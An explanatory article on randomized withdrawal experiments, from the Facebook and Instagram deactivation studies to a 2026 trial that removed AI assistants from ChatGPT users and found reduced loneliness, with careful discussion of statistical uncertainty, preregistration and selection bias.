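# Randomized withdrawal experiments for measuring AI assistants' causal effects on users

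## Withdrawal experiments and what they found about social media

In a withdrawal experiment, researchers randomly assign some existing users of a technology to give it up for a set time while others keep using it, then compare the two groups on outcomes such as mood, knowledge or political views. Economists and political scientists developed the design for Facebook and Instagram, where it is usually called a "deactivation" experiment because participants deactivate their accounts. In 2026 a Stanford-led team applied it to AI assistants, which are general-purpose conversational systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Most of the evidence, and most of what researchers know about how such experiments go wrong, still concerns social media.

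Researchers use randomized withdrawal experiments because heavy and light users of a technology differ in other ways too. Suppose a survey shows that people who spend three hours a day on Facebook are more anxious than people who spend ten minutes. Facebook may make them anxious, but anxious people may also turn to Facebook for distraction, or something else, such as losing a job, may cause both the anxiety and the free time. Statistical adjustment for factors such as age and income removes only the differences that researchers measured. Following the same people over time does not solve the problem either, because whatever led a person to cut down in March may also have changed their mood that month.

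*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) compared experimental results for about 31,000 users with the estimates that two non-experimental methods would have given for the same people. One method compared users with one another, and the other followed users over time. Both gave estimates with errors in unpredictable directions, sometimes with the wrong sign. Readers of the older literature therefore can't correct for the error by adjusting every estimate in the same direction. That literature is large, and one meta-analysis cited in the paper included 226 correlational studies.

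### Random assignment and the assignment effect

Random assignment removes the problem because chance determines who gives up the technology. In the largest example, academics and researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ran parallel experiments on the two platforms before the 2020 US presidential election. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) reports the political results, and the paper on emotional state reports the effects on mood. The team enrolled 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all of whom spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform and had said they would leave it for pay. The team randomly assigned 27% of them to a deactivation group, whose members would receive $150 for staying off the platform for the six weeks before election day. The other 73% formed the control group and would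 receive $25 for staying off for the first week only.

The control group took a week off so that everyone would have the experience of deactivating an account for money, and the groups would differ only in the length of the absence and the size of the payment. The experiments therefore measure the effect of five further weeks away. The control group was larger because each member of the deactivation group cost six times as much in incentives, so the unequal split gave more statistical precision per dollar.

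Because chance alone decides who lands in which group, the groups are similar on average in everything that could affect the outcome, including traits nobody measured, but they can still differ in any single experiment. In the 2020 Facebook experiment, the deactivation group by chance started out in a significantly worse emotional state than the control group, so a naive comparison would have made giving up Facebook look less beneficial than it was. The researchers had planned in advance to adjust for each person's initial answers, which removes much of the distortion. They had also sorted participants into 36 categories by party, race, time on the platform and residence in a swing state, and randomized within each category to keep the groups similar on those traits.

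The simplest result of such an experiment is the assignment effect, which statisticians call the intent-to-treat effect:

*assignment effect = average outcome of everyone assigned to give the technology up − average outcome of everyone assigned to keep it*

Researchers analyze people in the group the lottery assigned them to, even if they logged back in after three days or used Facebook all month. Dropping these people from the withdrawal group would leave only those who found it easy to stay away, and they may differ from the average member of the control group in the ways the lottery was supposed to even out.

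Estimating the effect of staying away, rather than the effect of being offered money to stay away, takes a further step. The effect of abstaining (which economists call the local average treatment effect) is the average effect of giving up the technology among people who do so because of their assignment. In the simplest case, researchers divide the assignment effect by the reduction in use that the assignment caused. If assignment improves mood by 0.052 units and cuts use by 87%, the effect of abstaining is 0.052 / 0.87, or about 0.060. This calculation assumes that assignment affects mood only by changing use. If the larger payment itself improved people's mood, researchers would wrongly attribute that improvement to the absence of Facebook. The headline figures from 2020 are all effects of abstaining, but they are close to the assignment effects because the deactivation groups used the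 platforms on nearly 90% fewer days than the control groups did.

### Units, uncertainty and plans made in advance

Mood and knowledge have no natural unit, so researchers state effects on them in standard deviations (SD). The SD measures how much people differ from one another on an outcome. Where scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of people lie within one SD of the average. An effect of 0.060 SD would move a person from the 50th percentile to the 52.4th. By comparison, college graduates in the 2020 control groups scored 0.54 SD higher than other people on a quiz about recent news, which is a large gap.

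Every estimate would have been slightly different if the random assignment had put different people in each group. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, computed by a method that would capture the true effect in 95 out of 100 repetitions of the experiment. Small experiments have wide intervals, and their estimates can differ widely. Among the earlier studies that Allcott and colleagues reviewed in their paper on emotional state, one with 151 participants found that a week without Facebook improved mood by 0.02 SD, while another with 140 participants found that a week without social media improved well-being by 0.47 SD. Across seven earlier experiments, the average interval was 0.28 SD wide, more than four times the width of the interval for Facebook in 2020. A finding of "no effect" from a small study means very little, because an interval that wide can also include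 sizable effects. A large study can rule out all but very small effects, as in 2020, when the intervals for the perceived legitimacy of the election excluded any effect beyond 0.04 SD in either direction.

Chance can also mislead researchers when they measure many outcomes. The 2020 team had 61 primary and secondary outcomes. A result usually counts as statistically significant if its p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the treatment did nothing, is below 5%. If giving up Facebook had changed none of the 61 outcomes, about three would still have passed that test by chance, and a researcher free to choose outcomes after seeing the results could have written a paper about those three.

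Preregistration takes away this freedom. Before seeing the data, researchers deposit a public plan that names the outcomes, the main analysis and the threshold for calling a result significant. The 2020 team registered its plan on September 22, just before the accounts were deactivated, and updated it on November 3, a day before the main follow-up survey opened. The plan committed the team to adjusted p-values, called q-values, which limit the share of false findings among all those declared significant. This adjustment changes some conclusions. Five weeks without Facebook lowered affective polarization, the gap between people's feelings toward their own party and toward the other one, by 0.031 SD. The p-value of 0.049 would just count as significant on its own, but the q-value of 0.189 is well above the threshold, so Allcott and colleagues report no significant effect.

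### What giving up Facebook changed

The 2020 experiments were modeled on an earlier one by a smaller team. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) randomly chose which of 2,897 Facebook users would deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Those who gave up Facebook spent less time online and more time watching television alone and socializing with family and friends. They knew less about the news, held less polarized political views and reported higher well-being. They also used Facebook much less after the experiment ended and placed a lower monetary value on it than before.

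News knowledge fell by 0.19 SD. *Testing the effects of Facebook usage in an ethnically polarized setting* (Asimovic, Nagler and colleagues, 2021) later used this figure as the benchmark for an experiment in Bosnia and Herzegovina. The results on polarization were more mixed than the summary suggests. Views on political issues moved closer together by a statistically significant 0.10 SD, but the 0.06 SD drop in hostility between supporters of the two parties was not significant.

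The loss of news knowledge appeared again two years later, in a study with roughly ten times as many participants. People without Facebook scored 0.098 SD lower at telling real recent events from invented ones. Fewer of them knew, for instance, that undercover agents had foiled a militia's plot to kidnap the governor of Michigan, or that Amy Coney Barrett had joined the Supreme Court. They also reported getting political information from other outlets, such as newspapers and television, slightly less often than the control group did, perhaps because people see much of those outlets' content through Facebook.

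Yet the plan's primary outcome for knowledge, an index that averages three quizzes, fell by only 0.033 SD (confidence interval −0.069 to 0.003), partly because another of the quizzes moved the other way. On that quiz, which tested whether people could tell true statements from misinformation then in circulation, the group without Facebook scored 0.042 SD higher. Fewer of its members believed, for example, that millions of fraudulent ballots had been cast. This improvement misses the preregistered threshold (q = 0.132), so it is at most suggestive evidence that Facebook spreads false belief. But the pattern makes sense if both real news and rumor travel on the platform. It also illustrates a risk of using indexes, because a reader who saw only the single knowledge score would have thought that little had changed.

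Political participation fell more than any other outcome, by 0.167 SD for Facebook and 0.090 SD for Instagram. The measure counts six activities, from attending a protest to talking politics with an acquaintance, but most of the drop came from posting about politics and signing petitions online. This is partly automatic, since a person without a Facebook account cannot post on Facebook. Turnout is a better test of whether political engagement weakened, and it did not change in either participants' own reports or the state voting records matched to them. The confidence intervals exclude effects on turnout larger than about 1.6 percentage points.

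The 2020 experiments did not replicate the 2018 finding on polarization. Effects on issue positions were indistinguishable from zero, and the intervals exclude effects larger than 0.04 SD, well below the 0.10 SD found two years earlier. Allcott and colleagues suggest that a single platform may matter less during a presidential campaign, when people hear political argument from every side, or that the results differ because the surveys asked about different issues. The data are not enough to tell which explanation is right. The point estimate for hostility between the parties was 0.031 SD. Such hostility has grown by about 0.021 SD a year in the United States since 1978, so the estimate equals about eighteen months of growth, which would not be trivial if the effect were real. Facebook may also polarize people slowly, over years, in which case five weeks away would undo little of the effect.

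To measure the effect on voting, the researchers scored a vote for Donald Trump as 1, a vote for Joe Biden as −1 and anything else as 0. Giving up Facebook lowered the average score by 0.026, the same change as if 1.3% of participants had switched from Trump to Biden. The p-value was 0.015, but the q-value was 0.076, just above the significance threshold. Participants' ratings of Trump barely changed, and Allcott and colleagues point out that such a small change would predict a change in the vote score of about 0.008, less than a third of the estimate. People rarely change their vote without changing their opinion of the candidate, so at least part of the 0.026 is probably noise.

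Mood improved a little. Participants reported how much of the time in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious, and the team combined the three answers into one index. Staying off Facebook raised the index by 0.060 SD, which remains clearly significant after adjustment for all 61 outcomes. Staying off Instagram raised it by 0.041 SD, which is not significant after the same adjustment (p = 0.016, q = 0.139). The average effect is equivalent to about 4% of people answering that they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes." Psychological treatments such as mindfulness training or cognitive behavioral therapy improve well-being by 0.27 SD on average, so the effect of leaving Facebook was about a fifth as large. It also offset more than half of the drop in mood in the control groups around the election.

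These answers come from people who knew they had given up Facebook. A withdrawal can't be hidden from participants the way a placebo can, and someone who expects to feel better without social media may report feeling better. The control group's week off reduces this problem, because everyone thought of themselves as taking part in a study about deactivation. Expectations can still bias reports of happiness, though they don't affect voting records or logs of app use.

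The researchers also broke the mood results down by age and sex, an analysis that the plan did not specify and that they label exploratory. Leaving Instagram improved mood most among women aged 18 to 24, by 0.111 SD. In every other group, the improvement was less than half that size and statistically indistinguishable from zero. This pattern fits a widespread worry about Instagram and young women, but the test for whether the four groups differ at all gives a p-value of 0.062. For Facebook, the age pattern was reversed, with larger effects among people over 35. A new experiment with its own plan would have to confirm both patterns before anyone could rely on them.

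One result from 2018 that did hold up well is that people do not fully return to a platform after leaving it. Almost two months after the payments stopped, the deactivation groups were still less likely to log in than the control groups, and over that period they spent 23% less time on Facebook and 15% less on Instagram. They also trusted political information from the platform they had left slightly less than before.

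### Bosnia, Cyprus and France

All of this evidence comes from one country during election seasons. In July 2019, Asimovic and colleagues had Facebook users in Bosnia and Herzegovina deactivate their accounts for the week around the anniversary of the 1995 Srebrenica genocide, when talk of the war intensifies online and offline. They preregistered the hypothesis that a week without inflammatory posts would improve users' attitudes toward the country's other ethnic groups.

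Instead, among the 353 people who finished the study, those assigned to leave Facebook reported 0.24 SD lower regard for other ethnic groups. The measure combined feelings of warmth, willingness to cooperate, social distance, and views of the other groups' character and opinions. Participants who left Facebook also reported spending more time with family and friends. Because neighbors in the country often belong to the same ethnic group, these participants may have spent the week hearing only one side's memories of the war, while people still on Facebook came across voices from the other side. Consistent with this explanation, when the researchers divided participants using census data, the effect appeared in ethnically uniform towns but not in mixed ones. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers devised it after seeing the result, and testing it meant splitting an already small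 sample in half. More people also dropped out of the group that had to give up Facebook than out of the control group.

A team with largely the same members repeated the experiment in Cyprus, using the same design and again a preregistered plan (Ašimović, Nagler and Tucker, 2023, *Replicating the Effects of Facebook Deactivation in an Ethnically Polarized Setting*). Anxiety fell, as it had in Bosnia, but the main effect on ethnic attitudes did not appear. The effect on attitudes again varied with the ethnic mix of people's offline contacts, though only in the part of the sample recruited in 2021. There is therefore still some evidence, though weaker, that the effect of leaving Facebook depends on whom people talk to instead. Of the two experiments so far, only the one in Bosnia found that leaving Facebook worsens ethnic attitudes in a divided society.

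A larger experiment took place during the 2022 French presidential election. In *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, Arceneaux, Foucault and colleagues (2024) enrolled 2,246 Facebook users and offered about half of them €80 to deactivate their accounts until after the second round of voting. Some of those offered the money also received advice on civility, privacy and checking information. The advice had little effect, and the results here come from the group that didn't receive it. Because the American and Bosnian studies had measured different things as polarization, the French team measured both hostility between parties and ideological camps and coldness toward citizens of North African or other African descent. They found no change in either.

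| Experiment | Time off | News knowledge (SD) | Polarization or hostility (SD) | Well-being (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States 2018, Facebook | 4 weeks | −0.19 | −0.10 on issues; −0.06 between parties (not significant) | higher |
| United States 2020, Facebook | 5 weeks more than controls | −0.098 | −0.031 between parties (not significant) | +0.060 |
| United States 2020, Instagram | 5 weeks more than controls | no significant effect on the overall index | −0.030 between parties (not significant) | +0.041 (not significant after adjustment) |
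| Bosnia and Herzegovina 2019, Facebook | 1 week | −0.27 | regard for other ethnic groups −0.24 | +0.18 (not significant at 5%) |
| France 2022, Facebook | several weeks | −0.07 (political news) | near zero | +0.05 |

The figures for Bosnia and France are assignment effects. In Bosnia this makes little difference, because nearly everyone who agreed to deactivate did so. In France, only a little over a third of those assigned to leave reported that they had stopped checking their feed altogether. Even if some misunderstood the question, the effect of abstaining may well be larger than the figures in the table.

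The differences between rows are easy to overinterpret. Chance alone could explain why news knowledge fell furthest in Bosnia, because the confidence interval around that −0.27 runs from roughly −0.48 to −0.06 and contains every other figure in the column. Asimovic and colleagues suggest that the drop was larger there because a week is too short for people to find other sources, and they may be right. Pooling the Facebook experiments, Arceneaux and colleagues estimate a gain in well-being of 0.05 SD, a loss of political knowledge of 0.09 SD and an effect on polarization centered on zero. They add that 0.05 SD is about the smallest improvement that people would notice in themselves.

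The experiments mostly found effects on knowledge and mood in the same direction, but of different sizes. The largest effects in the table come from the smallest experiment, the one in Bosnia. For polarization, even the direction of the effect differed between experiments. This is plausible because the effect of leaving Facebook depends on both what people's friends were posting there and whom they spend time with offline.

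### What changes with AI assistants

Nearly every mechanism that these researchers propose depends on the feed, the stream of posts that a platform shows each user. Arceneaux and colleagues attribute the loss of knowledge to people no longer seeing news that they hadn't looked for but that their friends posted on Facebook. Researchers propose that polarization comes from posts by like-minded friends and outrage at the other side, and they usually attribute the harm to mood to users comparing themselves unfavorably with the people they see. An AI assistant has no feed of friends' posts and instead responds to each user's requests. Someone who gives up an assistant therefore loses little news that they would have seen without asking, but does lose the answers to their questions. Whether that person ends up better or worse informed depends on where they take those questions instead, and the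 Facebook results do not indicate even the direction of the effect.

People also use assistants to draft letters, write code, explain homework and summarize documents. Without the assistant, they must do the work unaided, find other help or leave it undone. This adds outcomes to measure that hardly arose for Facebook, such as how good the work is, how long it takes and whether the user can still do it alone. Giving up an assistant for five weeks can also have more serious consequences than giving up Instagram. A programmer or a student may miss a deadline, and the people with the most to lose are the most likely to refuse to take part or to use the assistant anyway.

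Finally, giving up an assistant is harder to define than giving up Facebook. Facebook is one service with one login, and in 2020 Meta could switch off each participant's account and see who came back. Several companies offer assistants, and they and others build the same technology into search engines, word processors, email and phones. A participant who has closed a ChatGPT account may still read an AI-written summary above search results, or accept a sentence suggested by an email program, without thinking of either as using an assistant.

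## The 2026 trial that took AI assistants away from ChatGPT users

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a Stanford-led trial that ran from May to July 2026. The team randomly assigned 306 ChatGPT users in the United States to stay off all AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to do so for one day. The one-day break had much the same purpose as the control group's week off in the 2020 Facebook experiment, so the trial measures the effect of 13 further days away. Participants installed a browser extension that blocked 36 assistant websites. All of them used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and had agreed to abstain for $40 a week, some of which OpenAI funded.

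Dora Zhao, the study's lead author, gave two reasons for the design in an interview for *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing* (Dolan, 2026). First, research on chatbots and well-being had focused on people who use them for company, though companionship is a small fraction of assistant use. Second, many experiments had tested what happens when people start using AI, while her team wanted to know what sustained use does. About 85% of the participants named productivity as their most frequent use, and relationships or personal reflection made up only 3.2% of their past chats.

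Practical use could help or harm a person's social life. An assistant that finishes a chore quickly leaves more time for friends, but it may also answer a question that would otherwise have started a conversation with a colleague.

Participants filled in a long survey a week before the break, another halfway through it and a third at its end, with two shorter ones in between. On eleven days they also answered a few questions about their mood, how many people they had interacted with, and how long they had spent socializing and working. They filled in a follow-up survey two weeks after the break.

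### What changed during and after the break

Loneliness, measured with a standard questionnaire, the UCLA Loneliness Scale, fell by 0.099 SD relative to the control group (p = 0.028). A change of that size would move a person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.19 to −0.01 SD, so the true effect could be negligible or almost twice the estimate.

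People on the two-week break also interacted with more people in person, spent more time socializing and reported more social support. In the daily surveys, the groups differed more and more in how many people they had contact with as the break went on. An effect of novelty alone would more likely have shrunk. The team detected no change in working time. The table shows effects, in standard deviations (SD), on the psychological outcomes that the team measured both at the end of the break and two weeks later.

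| Outcome | End of the break | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.099 (p = 0.028) | −0.164 (p = 0.016, q = 0.047) |
| Emotional state | no significant difference | +0.076 (p = 0.294) |
| Broader well-being | no significant difference | +0.065 (p = 0.320) |
| Feeling competent | no significant difference | +0.181 (p = 0.004, q = 0.022) |
| Feeling autonomous | no significant difference | +0.181 (p = 0.025, q = 0.050) |

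The follow-up suggests that the drop in loneliness was more than a passing reaction to the break. It may also partly reflect lower AI use, since the two-week group said it was still using AI less, although ChatGPT's own records did not clearly confirm this. The estimate was larger at follow-up, but its interval, roughly −0.30 to −0.03 SD, contains the earlier estimate, so it does not show that the effect grew. It is also not an independent confirmation, because it comes from the same people and the same random assignment. If chance had put more people with improving social lives into the two-week group, both surveys would reflect that.

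The trial was too small to rule out an effect on emotional state as large as the one in the 2020 Facebook experiment. The interval at follow-up runs from about −0.07 to 0.22 SD, which includes the 0.060 SD improvement among people who left Facebook.

### How far to trust the loneliness result

Sample size is a problem for the loneliness result too. Zhao and colleagues recruited enough people to detect an effect of 0.3 SD, three times the effect they found. If the true effect is 0.10 SD, a simple comparison of two groups of 250 people would reach significance only about one time in five. The team's main model is more precise because it uses each participant's repeated answers, and the precision implied by its p-value raises the chance to about 60%.

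Low precision also tends to inflate the estimates that reach significance. In this trial, an estimate had to be about 0.09 SD or larger to be significant. A true effect of 0.05 SD would therefore either have gone undetected or have been estimated at almost twice its true size or more. The estimate of 0.10 SD is more likely to be too high than too low.

The main model also differs from the preregistered one. The plan specified an analysis of covariance (ANCOVA), which compares the groups at the end of the break after adjusting for each person's answers at the start. The published results instead come from a mixed-effects model, which uses every survey, accounts for the tendency of one person's answers to resemble each other, and includes demographic traits. There are good reasons to prefer this model, especially because a fifth of participants did not complete the final survey and it can use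 their earlier answers. But the p-value is 0.028, so a modest change of model could determine whether the result counts as significant.

Zhao and colleagues disclose the change of model. They also ran an ANCOVA that gave more weight to participants resembling those who had dropped out, and its estimates were similar in size and direction to the main ones. The results also stayed consistent when they left out the demographic traits. The switch of model is therefore unlikely to have created the effect. However, the result might not be significant under the planned ANCOVA, which uses fewer of the answers and usually gives a wider interval. The reported interval ends at −0.01, so even a slightly wider one could include zero.

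Another weakness is that the p-value of 0.028 for loneliness is not adjusted for multiple tests, although loneliness was one of four primary outcomes, alongside emotional state, subjective well-being and psychological needs such as competence and autonomy. The simplest adjustment, multiplying each p-value by the number of tests, would raise it to 0.112, well above the usual threshold of 0.05. However, this method is stricter than necessary when outcomes are related, as these are. The paper lists its departures from the plan, and a change of primary outcomes is not among them, so the team doesn't seem to have picked loneliness from a long list after seeing the data. The follow-up p-value for loneliness also remains just below 0.05 after adjustment.

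Taken together, the trial gives some evidence that the break made people less lonely, and weak evidence about how much.

### The displacement explanation

Zhao and colleagues propose that assistants displace conversations with other people. Choosing a product or looking for ideas at work gives people a reason to talk to somebody, even though neither is a social activity in itself. An assistant is always available and spares its user the awkwardness of asking another person for help, so the conversation never takes place. During the break, some participants asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues. The proposal extends a worry that Robert Kraut, one of the trial's authors, raised about the internet in 1998, that time online replaces time with other people. With assistants, people would lose conversations because they no longer ask each other for help, even if asking the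 assistant took only a minute.

To test this, the team ran an exploratory mediation analysis, a method for estimating how much of an effect on one outcome passes through another. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

*indirect effect = effect of the break on socializing × association between socializing and loneliness among people with the same assignment*

The results suggested that changes in socializing and in satisfaction with one's social life may help account for the drop in loneliness. This evidence is weaker than the comparison between the groups, because the lottery decided who gave up AI but not who then saw more of other people, so only the first factor in the formula comes from random assignment. Someone who starts a new relationship in the middle of the study will probably socialize more and feel less lonely, with or without ChatGPT. Feeling less lonely may also lead people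 to go out more. Either pattern could make socializing appear to explain part of the drop even if it contributed nothing. Social satisfaction is also close in meaning to loneliness, so the two would tend to move together whatever the cause.

A better test would add a third group whose members keep their assistants but agree to ask other people some of their questions first. If that group also became less lonely, that result would support the explanation.

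The other support comes from open-ended answers about how participants' social interactions had changed. Only 7.7% of these answers mentioned turning to people instead of AI. About 42% described little or no change, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Taking a two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness in users, study shows*. If 7.7% of the two-week group accounted for the entire average effect, each of them would have had to become about 1.3 SD less lonely, enough to move from the 50th percentile to the 10th. That is hard to believe after two weeks of asking people for help instead of AI. Perhaps many more participants did this and did not think it worth mentioning. Improved attention may also have contributed, since some participants described fewer distractions or feeling more present in conversation.

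The break reduced loneliness more among people who had used ChatGPT for longer, but the effect did not detectably vary with how much time people usually spent on AI each day. Zhao and colleagues suggest that assistants become more embedded in people's routines over the years. The pattern fits the explanation based on lost requests for help better than the one based on lost time, which predicts the largest effect among the heaviest daily users. But people who opened accounts early may differ from later users in age or occupation, and the trial did not randomize when people started using ChatGPT. The difference in effect between two halves of a sample also has about twice the margin of error of the overall effect, so the trial could easily have missed a real role for daily use.

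### Other evidence from France, South Korea and Italy

The Stanford-led trial appears to be the only randomized withdrawal of AI assistants from habitual users with published results so far. A smaller study without a control group, *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), looked more closely at what people do when they can't ask an assistant. Ten frequent users in South Korea, most of them students, gave up language models for four working days and kept a diary. Participants thought they burdened other people by asking them for help. One feared becoming a "finger prince," Korean slang for someone who bothers others with questions that are easy to look up. Going without language models led participants to ask people anyway, and two found this help better than the assistant's.

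These accounts support the idea that assistants spare people the social burden of asking for help. But participants also used search engines, accepted lower-quality work, or postponed tasks until the study ended. None of those responses involves another person, which may partly explain why so few answers in the American trial mentioned turning to others.

An assigned-use experiment, in which researchers tell people to use a technology, also linked AI to loneliness. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked a randomly chosen half of a sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool for 28 days. These participants became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed in mood than the control group, and they ate more dinners alone. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the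 moment*, puts the sample at 12,365 people and reports that the group assigned to use AI also spent less time in person with friends and family.

This experiment is statistically much stronger than the American one. Its preregistered plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026), sets a target sample size that could detect effects of about 0.06 SD and specifies adjustments for multiple tests within each family of related outcomes. But the researchers assigned people to talk about feelings, goals and worries, which rarely came up in the American participants' chats. Fréget told Osmonbekov that such conversations may sometimes reinforce grievances or prolong rumination, leaving a person less inclined to go out. That mechanism has little to do with asking ChatGPT for a recipe, so the French result cannot confirm the displacement explanation, even though both experiments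 suggest that AI use can make people lonelier.

### What the trial did not measure

Zhao and colleagues did not test participants' skills, factual beliefs or political views. At follow-up, people from the two-week group felt more competent, but the trial did not test whether they could do more without help. Working time did not change, but, as The Jerusalem Post points out, the trial did not establish whether the quality or quantity of work changed. It also had no news quiz like those in the Facebook experiments, so it does not show whether people without an assistant end up better or worse informed.

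Italy's ban on ChatGPT for several weeks in 2023 was an accidental withdrawal that gives some evidence about work, though the findings conflict. Researchers studied its effect on programmers using records from the coding platform GitHub. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) reports no overall effect on the quantity or quality of Italian users' output, and a rise in productivity among the less experienced. *Beyond Code* (2025) reports that novices' productivity fell by 15.2% and had not fully recovered four weeks after the ban ended. Because the ban applied to the whole country at once, no randomly chosen group of Italians kept access, and researchers had to compare Italian programmers with programmers elsewhere. The two papers may disagree because of how they chose that comparison group or how they defined a novice.

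Researchers at the University of Calgary plan to combine withdrawal with direct tests of thinking. Their call for volunteers, *How AI Chatbots Affect Cognition, Behavior, and Physiology across Access/Abstinence Phases*, describes a study lasting about two weeks in which participants go from normal use to a block they can bypass, then to a full block and back to normal use. Participants also visit a laboratory five times to complete thinking tasks while sensors record brain activity, heart activity, breathing and pupil size. If everyone goes through the phases in that order, the researchers will have trouble separating the effect of the block from improvement from practice.

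## Who takes part, what they are compared with, and who drops out

Researchers cannot force anyone to give up Facebook or ChatGPT, so withdrawal experiments rely on volunteers, and very few people who could volunteer do. For the 2020 experiments, Meta put invitations in the feeds of a random sample of users. Allcott and colleagues report how many people remained at each stage.

| Stage | Facebook | Instagram |
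|---|---|---|
| Received an invitation | 10.6 million | 2.6 million |
| Clicked on it | 673,388 | 319,271 |
| Agreed to take part and to deactivate for the payments offered | 52,821 | 51,955 |
| Entered the main analysis | 19,857 | 15,585 |

The last step removed people who did not finish the first survey, whom Meta could not match to their platform data, or who used the platform for 15 minutes a day or less. About one in 530 of the invited Facebook users were included in the analysis. Earlier experiments were similarly selective. In the 2018 experiment, 1.9 million people saw the recruitment ads and 2,897 entered the lottery. In the Bosnia experiment, the figures were 365,599 and 556.

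Participants in 2020 were more liberal than the average user and engaged more with civic content. Most of this difference arose when people decided whether to click on the invitation, and the mix changed little afterward. To correct for it, the researchers gave more weight to participants from underrepresented groups. But weighting can adjust only for measured traits, such as race, party, education and activity on the platform. People who match on all four may still differ in how much they would miss Facebook, and those who would miss it most are the least likely to sign up.

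Zhao and colleagues screened 7,900 ChatGPT users recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. They report that 2,895 were willing to abstain for $40 a week, that 1,250 met the screening criteria and were invited to the first survey, and that 625 entered the lottery. They don't explain how the first two numbers are related. Perhaps only 1,250 of the 2,895 also met the other requirements, such as using Chrome as their main browser and ChatGPT as their main assistant. Half of those invited never entered the lottery, only five of them because they failed attention checks.

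One in 13 of the people screened took part, a much higher rate than one in 530. But everyone on Prolific had already signed up to do studies for money, so much of the selection happened before screening.

### People who cannot spare the assistant

The requirement to use ChatGPT for 15 minutes a day excluded light users. The fixed payment also excluded people who needed an assistant too much to give it up at that price, and there are more than a few of them. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) reports that half of the American users it asked would have given up AI chatbots for a month for about $11, but 12% turned down $500. Frequent users and people who used chatbots at work wanted more money than others.

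How much people need an assistant also varies from week to week. One student in Oh and colleagues' South Korean diary study said she would not have joined if a coding assignment had been due, because she had never done one without ChatGPT. Even a heavily dependent user may therefore volunteer for a quiet week, and the researchers will then observe that person when they need the assistant least.

The clearest evidence of how refusal can distort a result comes from METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's first trial of programmers, in which 16 people listed 246 real tasks from software projects they already worked on. A simulated coin flip then decided for each task whether the programmer could use AI. Because the programmers described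 the tasks before the flip, they could not pick easier ones to do by hand. METR paid them $150 an hour. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, a result that applies to the tools of early 2025.

METR started a second trial in August 2025, paying 57 programmers $50 an hour. By then, many programmers used AI agents for much of their work, and METR (2026) reports that more of them refused to take part because they did not want to do half their tasks without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided listing tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours by hand.

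Suppose, for example, that a programmer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI would cut four of them to two hours each and the other six to nine hours each, reducing the total from 100 hours to 62, a saving of 38%. If the programmer lists only those six, the trial will measure a saving of 10%. Because the tasks are still randomly assigned, 10% is correct for the listed tasks, but it is far below the 38% saving across all ten.

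Some programmers also failed to finish tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. This is a more serious problem because it happens after randomization. If people abandon the tasks that take longest without AI, working without AI looks faster than it is, and the comparison is wrong even for the tasks on the list.

In the second trial, AI cut the time per task by an estimated 18% among the ten programmers who returned from the first trial and by 4% among new recruits. Both confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks the true savings were probably at least this large. It attributes the refusals mainly to programmers expecting more from AI, and partly to the lower pay.

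METR describes an alternative in which each programmer does either all tasks with AI or all tasks without it, which is close to a withdrawal experiment. Programmers could then no longer hold back individual tasks, but more of them would refuse to take part at all, and the estimates would be less precise. People who give up an assistant for two weeks can still put off their hardest tasks until they get it back, as some of the South Korean participants did.

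These experiments probably understate how much the average user's work suffers without an assistant, because people whose jobs depend on one stay out. The Stanford-led trial, for instance, found no change in working time, but people who would have had to work late every night without ChatGPT had good reason to turn down $40 a week.

The bias in the loneliness result could go either way. If assistants displace conversations, people who ask them everything have the most conversations to regain, and an experiment without those people will understate the benefit of a break. But people with helpful friends and colleagues can give up an assistant more easily than people with nobody else to ask, and an experiment that recruits mostly well-connected people will overstate the benefit for those who have nobody. For factual beliefs, the people who trust an assistant's answers most may be the least willing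 to give it up, and their beliefs might change most without it, though the direction is just as hard to predict.

Higher payments would bring in some of the people who refused. Researchers could also ask all applicants for the lowest payment they would accept and check whether the break has a larger effect on those who require more. If it does, the effect is probably larger still among people who refused.

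### A control group that also gives something up

If the control group in the Stanford-led trial had kept its assistants, people who had agreed to give up AI for money would have learned that they were getting neither the break nor the payment, and many might have quit. Those assigned to the break would have known that the researchers were interested in them, and could have guessed what they were supposed to feel. Social scientists call changes in answers or behavior that come from such guesses "demand effects."

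Giving the control group a short break, as the 2020 Facebook experiment did, reduces both problems. Everyone gives something up and earns something for it, so neither group has clearly missed out.

But participants still know which group they are in. Someone in a second week without ChatGPT, answering daily surveys about how many people they saw and how long they socialized, could easily guess that the researchers expected both numbers to rise. That person might round the numbers up, or might actually call a friend. The call would be a real change in behavior, but the survey would have caused it, and the researchers would attribute it to the absence of AI.

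Participants who wanted to please the researchers would probably have reported better moods and higher well-being too, but the trial found no significant change in either, which is evidence against a large effect of this kind. However, the trial could have missed small changes, and participants may have guessed that it was mainly about social life. Allcott and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that demand effects in Facebook experiments are limited, but say they cannot rule them out.

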